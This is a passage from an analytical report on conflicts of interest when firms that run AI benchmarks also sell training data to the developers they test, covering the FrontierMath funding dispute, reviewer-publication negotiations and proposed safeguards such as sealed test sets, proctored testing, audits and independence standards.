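The last number, c, is the customers' advantage after adjusting for their models' general ability. It would also rise if the firm made its training data the same way as its test items, or if models learned the firm's preferences in answers from that data. A customer that has signed a contract but hasn't yet trained on the data should have no advantage from either. If it still has one, someone should examine how the firm chose and graded the test items.

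With so few leading developers, the calculation would detect only gross favouritism. If there were four customers and four non-customers, and scores typically missed the prediction by 5 points, the customers' advantage would have to reach about 9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. AfterQuery claims every leading laboratory as a customer. If that's true, there are no non-customers among the leaders, and it would be more useful to check whether the biggest spenders do better than the others. Outsiders can't check this because suppliers don't publish what each customer spends.

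A firm can also favour some developers through access. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Arena did this by letting large developers test many private versions of a model, a practice that didn't depend on selling anything.

### Reporting improvement after a sale

Every data supplier would like to announce that a customer's score went up. A supplier that also runs the test can, perhaps without realising it, set up the comparison so that the score will almost certainly rise.

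Suppose the model failed the 96 sound tasks in the benchmark of 136 failures purely by bad luck, and has a 90% chance of solving each one on a new attempt. With no training, the same model would then solve about 86 of them on a second run and none of the 40 faulty tasks, so its score would rise from zero to about 64%. This is an extreme case of regression to the mean, and the effect would be smaller with real tasks, which differ in difficulty. An evaluator can avoid attributing this rise to the training data by rerunning the original model alongside the new one. If a report gives only the first and last scores, readers can't tell how much of the rise came from selecting tasks the model had failed.

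Choosing which customers to write about has a similar effect. Suppose ten developers buy data that doesn't improve their models, and each retests on 200 items. Chance alone moves each score by about 4 points, and the best of the ten will on average show a gain of about 6. The supplier can publish an entirely accurate case study of that gain. AfterQuery's article about NVIDIA's progress on GDPval may describe a real improvement, but a reader can't tell how many other customers' results the company had to choose from.

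A complete list of purchases and retests, including those with disappointing results, would settle this. Such results certainly exist, since Chinese developers often reject data that fails their own trials. Suppliers have no commercial reason to publish them, and developers may not want rivals to know what they bought.

### Delaying the correction of faulty items

If the evaluator discovers, after selling its practice conversations, that 15 of the original 30 failures came from a grading mistake, the old model should have scored 135, not 120. If the new model's passes include those 15 tasks, the improvement the evaluator has been advertising shrinks from 25 tasks to 10. The evaluator would also have to tell its customer that half of the weakness never existed. An evaluator that sold only the test would also be embarrassed by the mistake, but it wouldn't have taken money to fix that weakness.

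There is no documented case of a firm delaying a correction to protect sales, and slowness alone wouldn't prove one. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and took 18 months to publish an audit that found serious faults in it, even though it had no training data to sell for the test. Finding faults takes expert labour, and people tend to look for them only once scores stop rising. To tell whether a firm was just slow or was protecting its sales, an investigator would need three dates for each fault: when someone first complained, when staff confirmed it, and when the firm publicly corrected it. Sales made between the second and third dates would be strong evidence that the firm was protecting its sales.

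### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

In the best-documented dispute about money and a private AI test, a developer paid for the test itself and was not sold training data. The case is still useful because the organisation that made the test has publicly explained what it agreed to and what it regrets.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, many of which take an expert hours or days. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, made it with help from outside mathematicians. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and owns them. OpenAI also has the problem statements and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch held back.

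The public learned late that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI unveiled its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on the benchmark. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Epoch. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch not to disclose the funding until that day. An Epoch contractor then complained online that mathematicians who had contributed problems did not know of OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented an earlier disclosure. He wrote in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a condition of the deal.

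Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems. He noted that OpenAI staff had publicly called FrontierMath a "strongly held out" test, and he argued that a developer benefits greatly from having a test its models have never seen. That is a fair point, since a company that trained on the answers would lose a way to measure its own progress, but it would also gain an impressive score for a product launch. None of Epoch's statements suggests that OpenAI did train on the problems. However, a reader in December 2024 had no way to rule it out, and until that day didn't know it was a possibility.

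The 50 held-back problems give Epoch a partial check. Suppose a model scores 25% on the 250 problems that its developer has and 10% on the other 50. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. If the model scored 20% on the 50, the gap would be smaller than one standard error, and Epoch couldn't conclude anything from it. A set this small can expose a developer whose model has memorised many answers, but it will miss a modest advantage. The check also assumes that the two sets are equally hard.

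Epoch has since changed its practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Besiroglu promising to tell future contributors from the start about funding, data access and how the data will be used. The notes to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) now state that OpenAI paid for the test and has exclusive access to part of it, so readers of the chart can take that into account, as they could not in 2024.

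On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a second version of the test, which fixed errors in the problems themselves. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 original problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. The 350 included a later set of 50 especially hard problems, and the first 300 had been complete since February 2025. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Epoch as calling the error rate comparable to that of other major tests such as ImageNet. Epoch had no practice problems to sell and had professional mathematicians writing the questions, yet it took more than 15 months to issue this correction. A late correction from a data supplier therefore doesn't necessarily have a commercial motive.

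### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

OpenAI's contract with Epoch kept one fact about the funding undisclosed for a time. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises an October 2026 Reuters report on a wider dispute over what outside evaluators may say. Two people who knew about the talks told Reuters that, until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what reviewers of their models could publish. Both companies feared for their trade secrets, especially with reviewers who work inside the company and might later join a rival. The proposals included having the developer's staff watch the reviewers and barring anyone from reviewing two laboratories at once.

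Both companies had recently promised the opposite in public. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company should play no part in editing the main findings that reviewers publish, and OpenAI made a similar statement within days. One of the two sources said Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

The companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that reviewers it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while new firms must let it review and approve their reports until they have learned how its models work. OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports but usually removes confidential details, and that reviewers may disclose large cuts. At least one contract that Reuters saw is more generous and allows reviewers to publish confidential details without consent.

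These talks concern reviewers with inside access, and the article doesn't mention training data. A public leaderboard is in a stronger position, because anyone can buy access to a released model and publish the score. The developer gains leverage when the evaluator needs something more, such as access to an unreleased model or a contract for next year. An evaluator that also hopes to sell the developer several million dollars' worth of data needs much more. Even if no contract gave the developer a veto, the evaluator's managers would know that an unwelcome report could lose them the sale.

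Letting developers veto reports would also bias the public record, even if every report is accurate. Suppose half of an evaluator's reports are favourable and half aren't, and developers block three in five of the unfavourable ones. About 71% of the published reports will then be favourable. Readers would need to know how many reports the evaluator had written, including unpublished ones.

### What restrains a firm that tests and sells

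A supplier with a public test can reasonably answer much of this by saying that its reputation is worth more than any one sale. Sacra thinks AfterQuery has used its published research to persuade buyers that its experts measure real work, and counts that credibility among the company's commercial defences. AfterQuery has a lot to protect, since its valuation was $300 million in April 2026 and $3.2 billion by September, according to press reports relayed by TMTPost for the later figure.

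Economists would write the argument as an inequality. Bending a result doesn't pay if

p × L > G

where G is the extra profit from bending it, p is the chance that somebody finds out and L is the loss if they do. For a firm that would gain $1 million and stands to lose $50 million, honesty is the better bet as soon as the chance of exposure exceeds 2%. A large, well-known firm with years of orders ahead of it has a large L. The argument is weaker for some of the start-ups in Huxiu's November article, whose founders admitted that they had no technical advantage and were trying the business for half a year while developers had money to spend.

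High valuations can also have the opposite effect. An investor told Huxiu that one young data company, then raising money at a $2.5 billion valuation, had to come up with a new story to justify the price. A firm under that pressure may care more about next quarter's growth, which raises G, than about its test's reputation in five years.

The weak point of the argument is p, the probability of detection. Outsiders can't read a private test, so they have little chance of noticing that its tasks favor the training data the evaluator sells, or that the evaluator was late to correct an error. The evaluator's customers have the most information, but a customer whose score has just risen may not want to investigate. Still, developers do react to conflicts of interest they can see. Some pulled work from Scale when Meta bought a stake in the company, although that conflict came from ownership, not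 data sales.

Developers also check what they buy. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, reports that some of them, including Anthropic, have tried many suppliers, and she doubts that any of these start-ups has a lasting advantage. If switching is that easy, a supplier whose benchmark exaggerates a weakness will lose the customer once the buyer's training runs show no benefit. This is probably buyers' best protection against worthless data.

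This works less well when the purchase isn't really about the data. In Huxiu's November article, a purchasing manager says that large Chinese developers had approved big data budgets for the year, and that buying more could hardly make the results worse. Others in the trade say that a supplier's real advantage is knowing the person who controls the budget. The article also relays a report that some suppliers have offered shares or a cut of the profits to people who influence the orders. These sources are again unnamed, but what they describe is ordinary in corporate purchasing. A buyer who places an order because of a connection may not insist on a careful training run.

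The buyer's check doesn't protect a company that later uses the ranking to choose a model, because that company took no part in the sale and has no training run of its own to check.

Competing tests help such readers more. Sacra reports that Mercor, Scale and Labelbox, another data company, are all building their own tests and leaderboards, and expects buyers to have several credible-looking rankings to choose from. Anyone could then see if a model came first in the ranking of a firm that supplied its data but sixth in three others. Comparing rankings may expose this kind of favouritism because the firms have different customers. But all of the firms Sacra lists sell data, so they share an interest in finding that models still need a great deal of expert training. Having more rankings also makes it easier for a developer to find a flattering one to quote.

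Developers also have a conflict of interest when they write their own tests. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. That selection rule is sensible, but OpenAI chose it, wrote the test and ranks its own models on it. A developer can also drop a test it does badly on and put a new one in its launch announcement. The alternative to a supplier's benchmark may therefore come from a company with an even bigger stake in the result. At least readers who see OpenAI's name on a test know its interest in the result. Scale introduced itself as a third-party evaluator when it opened its leaderboards, and readers who took that at face value might not have asked who its customers were.

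### Comparisons with credit ratings and governance ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s the large ones have earned most of their money from the borrowers they rate. They too argued that their reputation kept them honest, since nobody would pay for a rating that investors didn't believe. But in the years before 2008, they gave their highest grade to many mortgage securities that then collapsed. A bank that disliked one agency's provisional view could take its business to another, so competition didn't necessarily make any of the agencies stricter. A developer can similarly choose which leaderboard to put in its announcement.

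A credit rating agency has a financial incentive to give generous ratings from the start, whereas a data supplier may benefit more from a harsh first score. A rating agency's mistakes are also easier to trace, because defaults are public and a researcher can later count how many top-rated bonds failed. If a model that scored well in tax law gives bad tax advice to thousands of separate clients, there will be no comparable public record linking those errors to the score.

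Governance raters are closer to the arrangement described here. Institutional Shareholder Services scores how well companies govern themselves and advises investors how to vote at shareholder meetings, while a related business sells companies tools and advice on governance. A company with a poor score can therefore pay the same group for help in understanding it. The company might respond by putting more independent directors on its board, which could improve its score whether or not the new directors oversee the managers any better. Same-recipe data could likewise raise a language model's score whether or not the model gets better at what the test is meant to measure. The evaluator has an advantage over the governance rater, though, because a developer can train a second copy of the model without the data and compare the two, while a company can't make the same comparison between its old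 and new boards.

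## Ways to keep testing separate from selling, and what each one fixes

Accountants used to sell advice freely to the companies they audited. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and in 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling certain services to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of accounting systems. An auditor that had designed a client's accounting system would be checking its own work, as does an evaluator that makes a developer's training data and then retests the developer's model.

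No comparable law seems to exist for firms that test AI models. Some evaluators have adopted their own safeguards and researchers have proposed others, but most deal with only one part of the problem.

### Banning data sales to tested developers

A ban modelled on the accounting rule would stop a firm from selling training data to any developer whose models it tests. The firm would no longer gain sales by finding weaknesses that its data could fix, or by reporting that the data had fixed them. The ban would also stop people who know the private test from writing training data for the developers whose models take it.

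The accounting rule applies client by client, so a firm can audit one bank and advise another. An evaluator that runs a leaderboard can't divide its customers this way, because readers want to see all the leading models on the leaderboard. The ban would therefore force most evaluators to choose between testing and selling data. In the earlier example of a $20,000 test and $100,000 of practice conversations, an evaluator that chose testing would lose five-sixths of its income from the customer. Mercor would presumably give up its leaderboards before its data business. The public would then lose the APEX tests, and developers could no longer hire one firm to diagnose a weakness and fix it.

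A ban on evaluators selling training data would need to cover companies with the same owner, or a firm could avoid it by splitting in two. It wouldn't stop a lawyer who grades for the evaluator from also writing training tasks for an unrelated supplier. The developer would still pay for the test itself, as companies pay their auditors.

Softer rules are possible. Sarbanes-Oxley, for instance, lets auditors sell tax services if a committee of the client's directors approves in advance. *Providing evaluation services*, a rule in the US government's Federal Acquisition Regulation, covers contractors hired to compare bids for government purchases. The version in force in December 2025 bars them from evaluating their own bids or a competitor's "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". Officials decide which safeguards are good enough, but an AI evaluator with no such official above it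 would decide for itself.

### Disclosing customers and revenue

Some non-profit evaluators already publish their funding sources. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a research organisation, was last updated in November 2026 and requires it to report each year what share of its revenue came from AI developers and their employees. In 2025, 32% came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations with no conditions attached, and nothing came from the companies themselves. Transluce also promises to say whether a developer paid for an evaluation.

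A firm that sells training data to the developers it tests would need to disclose those sales. Next to each score, it could state whether the developer had bought data in the same field, when the data was delivered, and roughly how much of the firm's income comes from that developer. The dates matter because data delivered after a model was finished can't have affected its score. Developers may well object, since a list of their purchases would show rivals what they were working on. Reporting only broad fields and spending ranges would reveal less.

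Disclosure is easy, but readers must still work out how the conflict affected the result. If a customer's model scores 70 and another developer's scores 65, readers who know about the sale don't know whether to subtract two points or ten. If every leading developer is a customer, as AfterQuery claims, the same notice will appear beside all their scores and won't help readers compare them.

### Separating the people and the items

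A firm that continues to both test models and sell training data can at least give the two jobs to different people. For example, the tax lawyers who write and grade the private test would never write training tasks about tax. The firm would keep the two sets of files in separate systems and record who opened the test. When it needed training data for a weakness, the training writers would get only a short description of the weakness, with no details of the tasks the model had failed.

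Having different people write the test and the training data should prevent most leaks by staff and keep the model from learning the test writers' personal habits, the problem Geva and colleagues studied. But it won't remove preferences that everyone at the firm shares. If both groups work from the same instructions on what makes a good legal memo, the model will still learn what the graders like. The two groups would need different instructions, and preferably different source documents.

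The main drawback is that the firm has to divide its experts. A firm with 30 people who can write hard questions on international tax might end up with 15 on each side. It also gives up much of the advantage of having one firm do both jobs, and the same managers still receive the income from both sides. Outsiders can't see whether the separation exists, so they have to take the firm's word for it or have somebody check.

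### Giving the sealed set to someone else

An evaluator can protect the final measurement by giving part of its test to another organisation, the custodian. Before testing any model, the evaluator would split its items at random, keep one part as the diagnostic set and send the rest to the custodian as the sealed set. The custodian would run the models on the sealed set and report only total scores and margins of error. The three-test comparison would then have its sealed score without relying on the data seller's promise that nobody had looked at the failures.

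SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, does something similar without an outside custodian. It keeps some tasks private and regularly checks whether models do worse on them than on its other tasks. It reports only summary statistics so that developers can't work out which tasks to train for, and it bars them from training on any part of its tests. SecureBio can be this strict because it isn't trying to sell anyone a list of weaknesses. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a proposal on an online forum, would have outside organisations run tests that companies now keep to themselves. The organisation running the tests wouldn't depend on any single funder, and AI companies would have no seats on its board.

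Giving away some items leaves the evaluator with fewer for diagnosis. Splitting 400 items into two sets of 200 raises the standard error of a 70% score from 2.3 points to 3.2 on each set. The custodian also needs secure computers and, for legal memos, its own experts or a reliable automatic judge. If it used the evaluator's graders, their preferences would affect the sealed score too.

The people who wrote the sealed questions would still remember them after the files moved to a custodian, so they would have to stay out of data production, at least in that field. The questions would still end up in developers' logs whenever the custodian tested a commercial model, and training data made by the same recipe as the test would still raise the sealed score.

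### Limiting entries and replacing items

Scale AI's entry rule for its SEAL leaderboards addresses the problem of test questions remaining in developers' logs. By default, Scale accepts a developer's models only the first time it sends the questions to any of them. It can make an exception for a major launch if it thinks the risk of overfitting is low, but the leaderboard then shows the model greyed out with a warning.

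Under this rule, the evaluator could publish the first customer-service score of 120 as usual. The second score of 145 could appear only greyed out, because the developer's servers had already received the questions. This would make the retest less useful for advertising the training data. But a developer that bought the data before its first test would still get an ordinary listing, because the rule covers only what the developer may have seen. The supplier's writers can know what is on the test without the developer's logs.

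Under a strict entry rule, the evaluator needs new questions whenever a developer releases a model. Scale planned to provide them by refreshing its test sets several times a year. But replacing every question makes scores hard to compare over time. If a model scores 72% on the old set and its successor scores 68% on the new one, the successor might be worse or the new questions might be harder. To find out, the evaluator also has to run the old model on the new questions.

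Replacing tasks gradually is cheaper. An evaluator with 200 tasks could retire the oldest 50 in each round, so that no task stayed in use for more than four rounds. Suppliers quote 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for a record of a complex office task, so 50 replacements would cost about $70,000. Gradual replacement limits the damage from a leaked task, but at the next retest the staff would already have studied failures on 150 of the 200 tasks. The evaluator could report results on the 50 new tasks separately, although a score of 70% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points. New tasks from the same template would still resemble the training data.

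If evaluators published retired tasks as well as replacing them, outsiders could look for the sort of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. A developer that had bought training data could compare it with the test items, and might find copied tasks or hundreds of conversations that followed the test's template. By then the developer would have paid for the data and perhaps advertised the score, but it could stop buying from that supplier.

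Once the items are public, anyone can train on them, so the evaluator can't use them for private scores again. Other suppliers can also see what the test is like, which makes it easier to produce training data made the same way as the test but reduces the advantage of the firm that wrote it.

### Proctored tests

Exam boards don't let candidates take the paper home, and Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose similar supervision for AI models. Their scheme, PeerBench, would work roughly as follows:

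1. A network of outside contributors writes the questions and keeps them secret until the test.
2. Before the test, the contributors publish a fingerprint of the questions and answers.
3. Every model runs in the same sealed computing environment, which records all inputs and outputs.
4. After the test, the contributors reveal a random selection of items so that others can check them against the fingerprints.
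5. In each round, the organisers retire a fixed share of the items. They can release these for research but never use them for new scores.

The fingerprint in step 2 is a hash, a short code that a standard program H calculates from a file. To prevent anyone from guessing an item and testing the guess, the author can add a long random string r:

c = H(item, r)

The evaluator publishes a code, c, calculated from a test item and a value, r, and later reveals the item and r. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, and the code will almost certainly differ if even one comma in the item has changed. Suppose an evaluator publishes separate codes for 200 items, changes 10 of the items after seeing the results, and then has to reveal 40 chosen at random. The check would catch the evaluator about 90% of the time. Publishing codes therefore makes it risky to change an answer key to help a customer,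 but it doesn't show who saw the items beforehand or whether the items were any good.

The sealed environment would also keep the questions out of developers' logs, provided the test doesn't run on their own servers. But a company with a valuable unreleased model may refuse to send its files elsewhere. PeerBench tries to deter contributors from misbehaving with reviews, reputation scores and penalties, and it would disqualify anyone proven to have leaked questions. The supervised run itself, however, wouldn't prevent a contributor from working for a data supplier, or stop training data made the same way as the test questions from raising the score.

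Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype of the scheme. They admit that it takes more work to set up, and they propose using it in addition to public tests when results are important.

### Private questions and a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an answer is right and the formula for the total score. The design is an account of the ability the test should measure, with evidence that the test measures it.

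They point to the SAT, an American university entrance exam, as one example to follow. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the current questions confidential and supervises the exam. It publishes detailed specifications, its reasons for testing particular skills and studies of how well scores predict university grades. For the customer-service test, the equivalent of those studies would be checking whether AI models with higher scores also settle more refunds correctly in real shops. An evaluator whose test rewarded only its own experts' preferences would struggle to produce such evidence.

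Another useful model is NIST's face-recognition test. Vendors submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the vendors have never seen. NIST publishes its procedures, standard error rates and detailed results, including how accuracy differs between groups of people. It has no commercial stake in which vendor does best. The test depends on this independence as much as on the hidden photographs, and a data supplier couldn't gain that independence by publishing more documents.

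Truong and colleagues rate SEAL high on keeping its content private but only low to moderate on the openness of its design. They note that Scale's training data may follow patterns that also appear in its tests. Publishing more of the design would help outsiders judge whether a test covers the right skills and whether the supplier left out skills it had no data for, but it wouldn't show how closely the training data resembled the hidden questions.

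The proposal would also let this kind of firm keep its rubrics secret, because it counts the rule for marking answers as content. That is awkward, since the rubrics are where the preferences of the firm's experts matter most. Truong and colleagues give a reason for hiding scoring rules, arguing that Arena's public formula gave developers something to aim at. But the firm's own writers would already know the hidden rubrics, while outsiders wouldn't know enough to object. At the least, an independent reviewer would need to read the rubrics.

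A public design also helps anyone who wants to write practice material. The College Board accepts this and gives everyone free official SAT practice tests. An AI evaluator could offer its training data to all developers on the same terms. It would still have a financial interest in low scores, but no single customer would have an advantage.

### Outside audits of the evaluator

An outside auditor could check much that an evaluator's public documents leave out. An auditor of the customer-service firm would get the 200 test tasks, the 500 conversations the firm had sold and the grading records. A program could rank the 100,000 possible pairs of task and conversation by similarity, so that a person would read only the closest pairs. The auditor would also need to look for shared templates, which the usual detection methods miss.

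The auditor could also read the records of how the firm chose its tasks, including the tasks it dropped because models solved them. It could compare the date staff confirmed that an item was faulty with the dates of later sales. To check whether graders favoured a customer, it could have other experts regrade some replies without knowing which models wrote them.

This is expensive, and every auditor who reads the test could leak it. The evaluator may also try to restrict what the auditor can publish. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced models, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. An auditor of an evaluator that sells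 data would need at least that right, since almost everything it examined would be secret.

Truong and colleagues say Scale's outside review of its leaderboards is still only planned. Someone would also have to decide who is qualified to do the review, a question Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises about the independent assessments in the White House's AI accord. She runs a firm that sells accredited assessments, so strict requirements might bring it business. If the evaluator chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has its own reason to be lenient.

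### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to deal with that problem comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to have yearly pollution audits by private firms. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half of the plants kept the old system, while for the rest:

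1. The organisers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool of money.
3. Independent staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so poor equipment or training can't fully explain the false reports.

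Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most. Because the first three changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment without back-checks, for example, might have achieved much less.

AI developers could pay into a fund that chooses evaluators and pays their fees. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a fund, set up with help from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them. It points out that companies still produce their own safety evaluations or select the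 outside firms that do. A fund run by the developers' association would resemble the Gujarat system less than an independent clearinghouse would.

Random assignment is harder to copy. Any competent auditor can measure smoke from a chimney, but Mercor's and Scale's tests contain different questions, so assigning a developer to one or the other would change the test as well as the tester. The fund could instead randomly assign who runs and grades a given test, but the test's owner would then have to share the questions.

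Back-checks would carry over more easily. The fund could send a sample of graded replies to experts at another firm, without the models' names or the original marks. If the second group were stricter with every model, that alone wouldn't indicate bias. If the original graders were more generous mainly towards models whose developers had bought their data, someone should investigate, though the cause might only be shared taste. A legal memo also has no true score to check against, so some disagreements would remain matters of opinion.

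The Gujarat reform changed how auditors earned their audit fees, but an evaluator that sells training data earns most of its money outside of testing. Paying evaluators centrally would do little about their hope of selling data to the developers they test, unless such sales were also banned.

### What current standards and laws cover

The most specific standard for outside evaluators is AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing and research organisations, published it on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. The standard requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts in each evaluation. It also bars the developer from having "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator.

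These clauses don't mention sales of training data. A large data contract is a potential conflict, so an evaluator following AEF-1 should disclose it. But the contract would break the rule on control only if the evaluator depended on it so heavily that the developer could tell it what to do. A firm could therefore sell a developer training data, disclose the sale and still call its test independent under AEF-1.

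Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds other gaps. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time. This question misses people who left recently or are discussing a job. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months. The AEF-1 question would also miss an expert who wrote training data for the developer last month as a contractor for the evaluator, because that person never worked for the developer.

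Bak-Coleman adds that the rule on control covers only the company whose model is being tested. If Scale applied AEF-1 when testing a Google model, it would have to disclose Meta's 49% stake, but the rule wouldn't prohibit it. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter. On the panels that write their medical guidelines, a member with ties to a competing company can discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

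In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's own members have close ties to AI companies through their donors and staff. The complaint has some force, since more than a third of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from employees of two developers. But Transluce published those figures itself, and the data suppliers that run leaderboards don't publish comparable figures. An evaluator that refuses money can still have ties to developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. An evaluator that expects to need such access again may be reluctant to offend the company that provides it.

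The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) says that evaluators who work inside leading AI companies should have no "other significant commercial business" with them. That rule would surely cover a contract for millions of dollars' worth of training data. More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the chief executive of Vals AI, which sells testing. But the letter isn't binding and doesn't define "significant". It also applies only to evaluators with inside access, so a firm that tests released models from outside could ignore it.

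The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories with the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a company has searched early and found nobody suitable. The code is voluntary, though signing it helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act. It covers severe risks, such as help with making weapons, but not commercial rankings of legal or customer-service work. It doesn't list selling training data among the dealings that would compromise an evaluator's independence. The AI Office has since held a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators need, which the European Commission describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

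Selling training data has not stopped Scale AI from counting as an independent evaluator in the United States. The company's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* announced that the government's AI Safety Institute had chosen it for that role. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys the many plans for outside assessment that lawmakers, officials and companies have since proposed. Any of these plans could borrow the accounting rule and define independence by what else the evaluator sells.

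### Which safeguard helps with which problem

In the table, "shared graders" means that the people who made the training data, or colleagues with the same preferences, also grade the test.

| Safeguard | Leaked items | Same-recipe data | Shared graders | Financial bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on data sales to tested developers | Stops leaks through deliveries, but not through developers' logs | Prevents most of it, unless experts also work for other suppliers | Prevents most of it, with the same exception | Removes the income from data, but not from test fees |
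| Disclosure of customers and revenue | No effect | Tells readers where to suspect it | Tells readers where to suspect it | Reveals the conflict, but leaves it in place |
| Separate staff and item pools | Reduces leaks by staff | Reduces it if instructions and sources also differ | Reduces personal preferences, but not shared ones | Little effect |
| Sealed set held by a third party | Good protection, except from developers' logs and authors' memories | No effect | Helps only if the custodian uses other graders | Makes the final score harder to influence |
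| SEAL's entry rule | Limits the use of logged questions | No effect | No effect | Makes a retest after a sale less useful for advertising |
| Retirement and replacement of items | Limits how long a leak matters | Little effect if new items follow the old recipe | No effect | No effect |
| Publication of retired items | Lets buyers find copies afterwards | Lets buyers see the resemblance afterwards | Little effect unless rubrics are included | Can expose slanted selection and faulty items, but late |
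| Proctored testing | Good protection if the model runs outside the developer's servers | No effect | No effect | Makes it risky to change items after seeing results |
| Private content with a public design | Keeps items hidden from outsiders | Gives other suppliers the recipe too | Little effect if rubrics stay private | Can expose a slanted choice of skills |
| Outside audit | Can find copies and paraphrases | Can find shared templates and sources | Can find it by having others regrade replies | Can find evidence of it, if the auditor is independent |
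| Central payment, random assignment and back-checks | No effect | No effect | Back-checks can find it | Reduces bias from test fees, but not from data sales |
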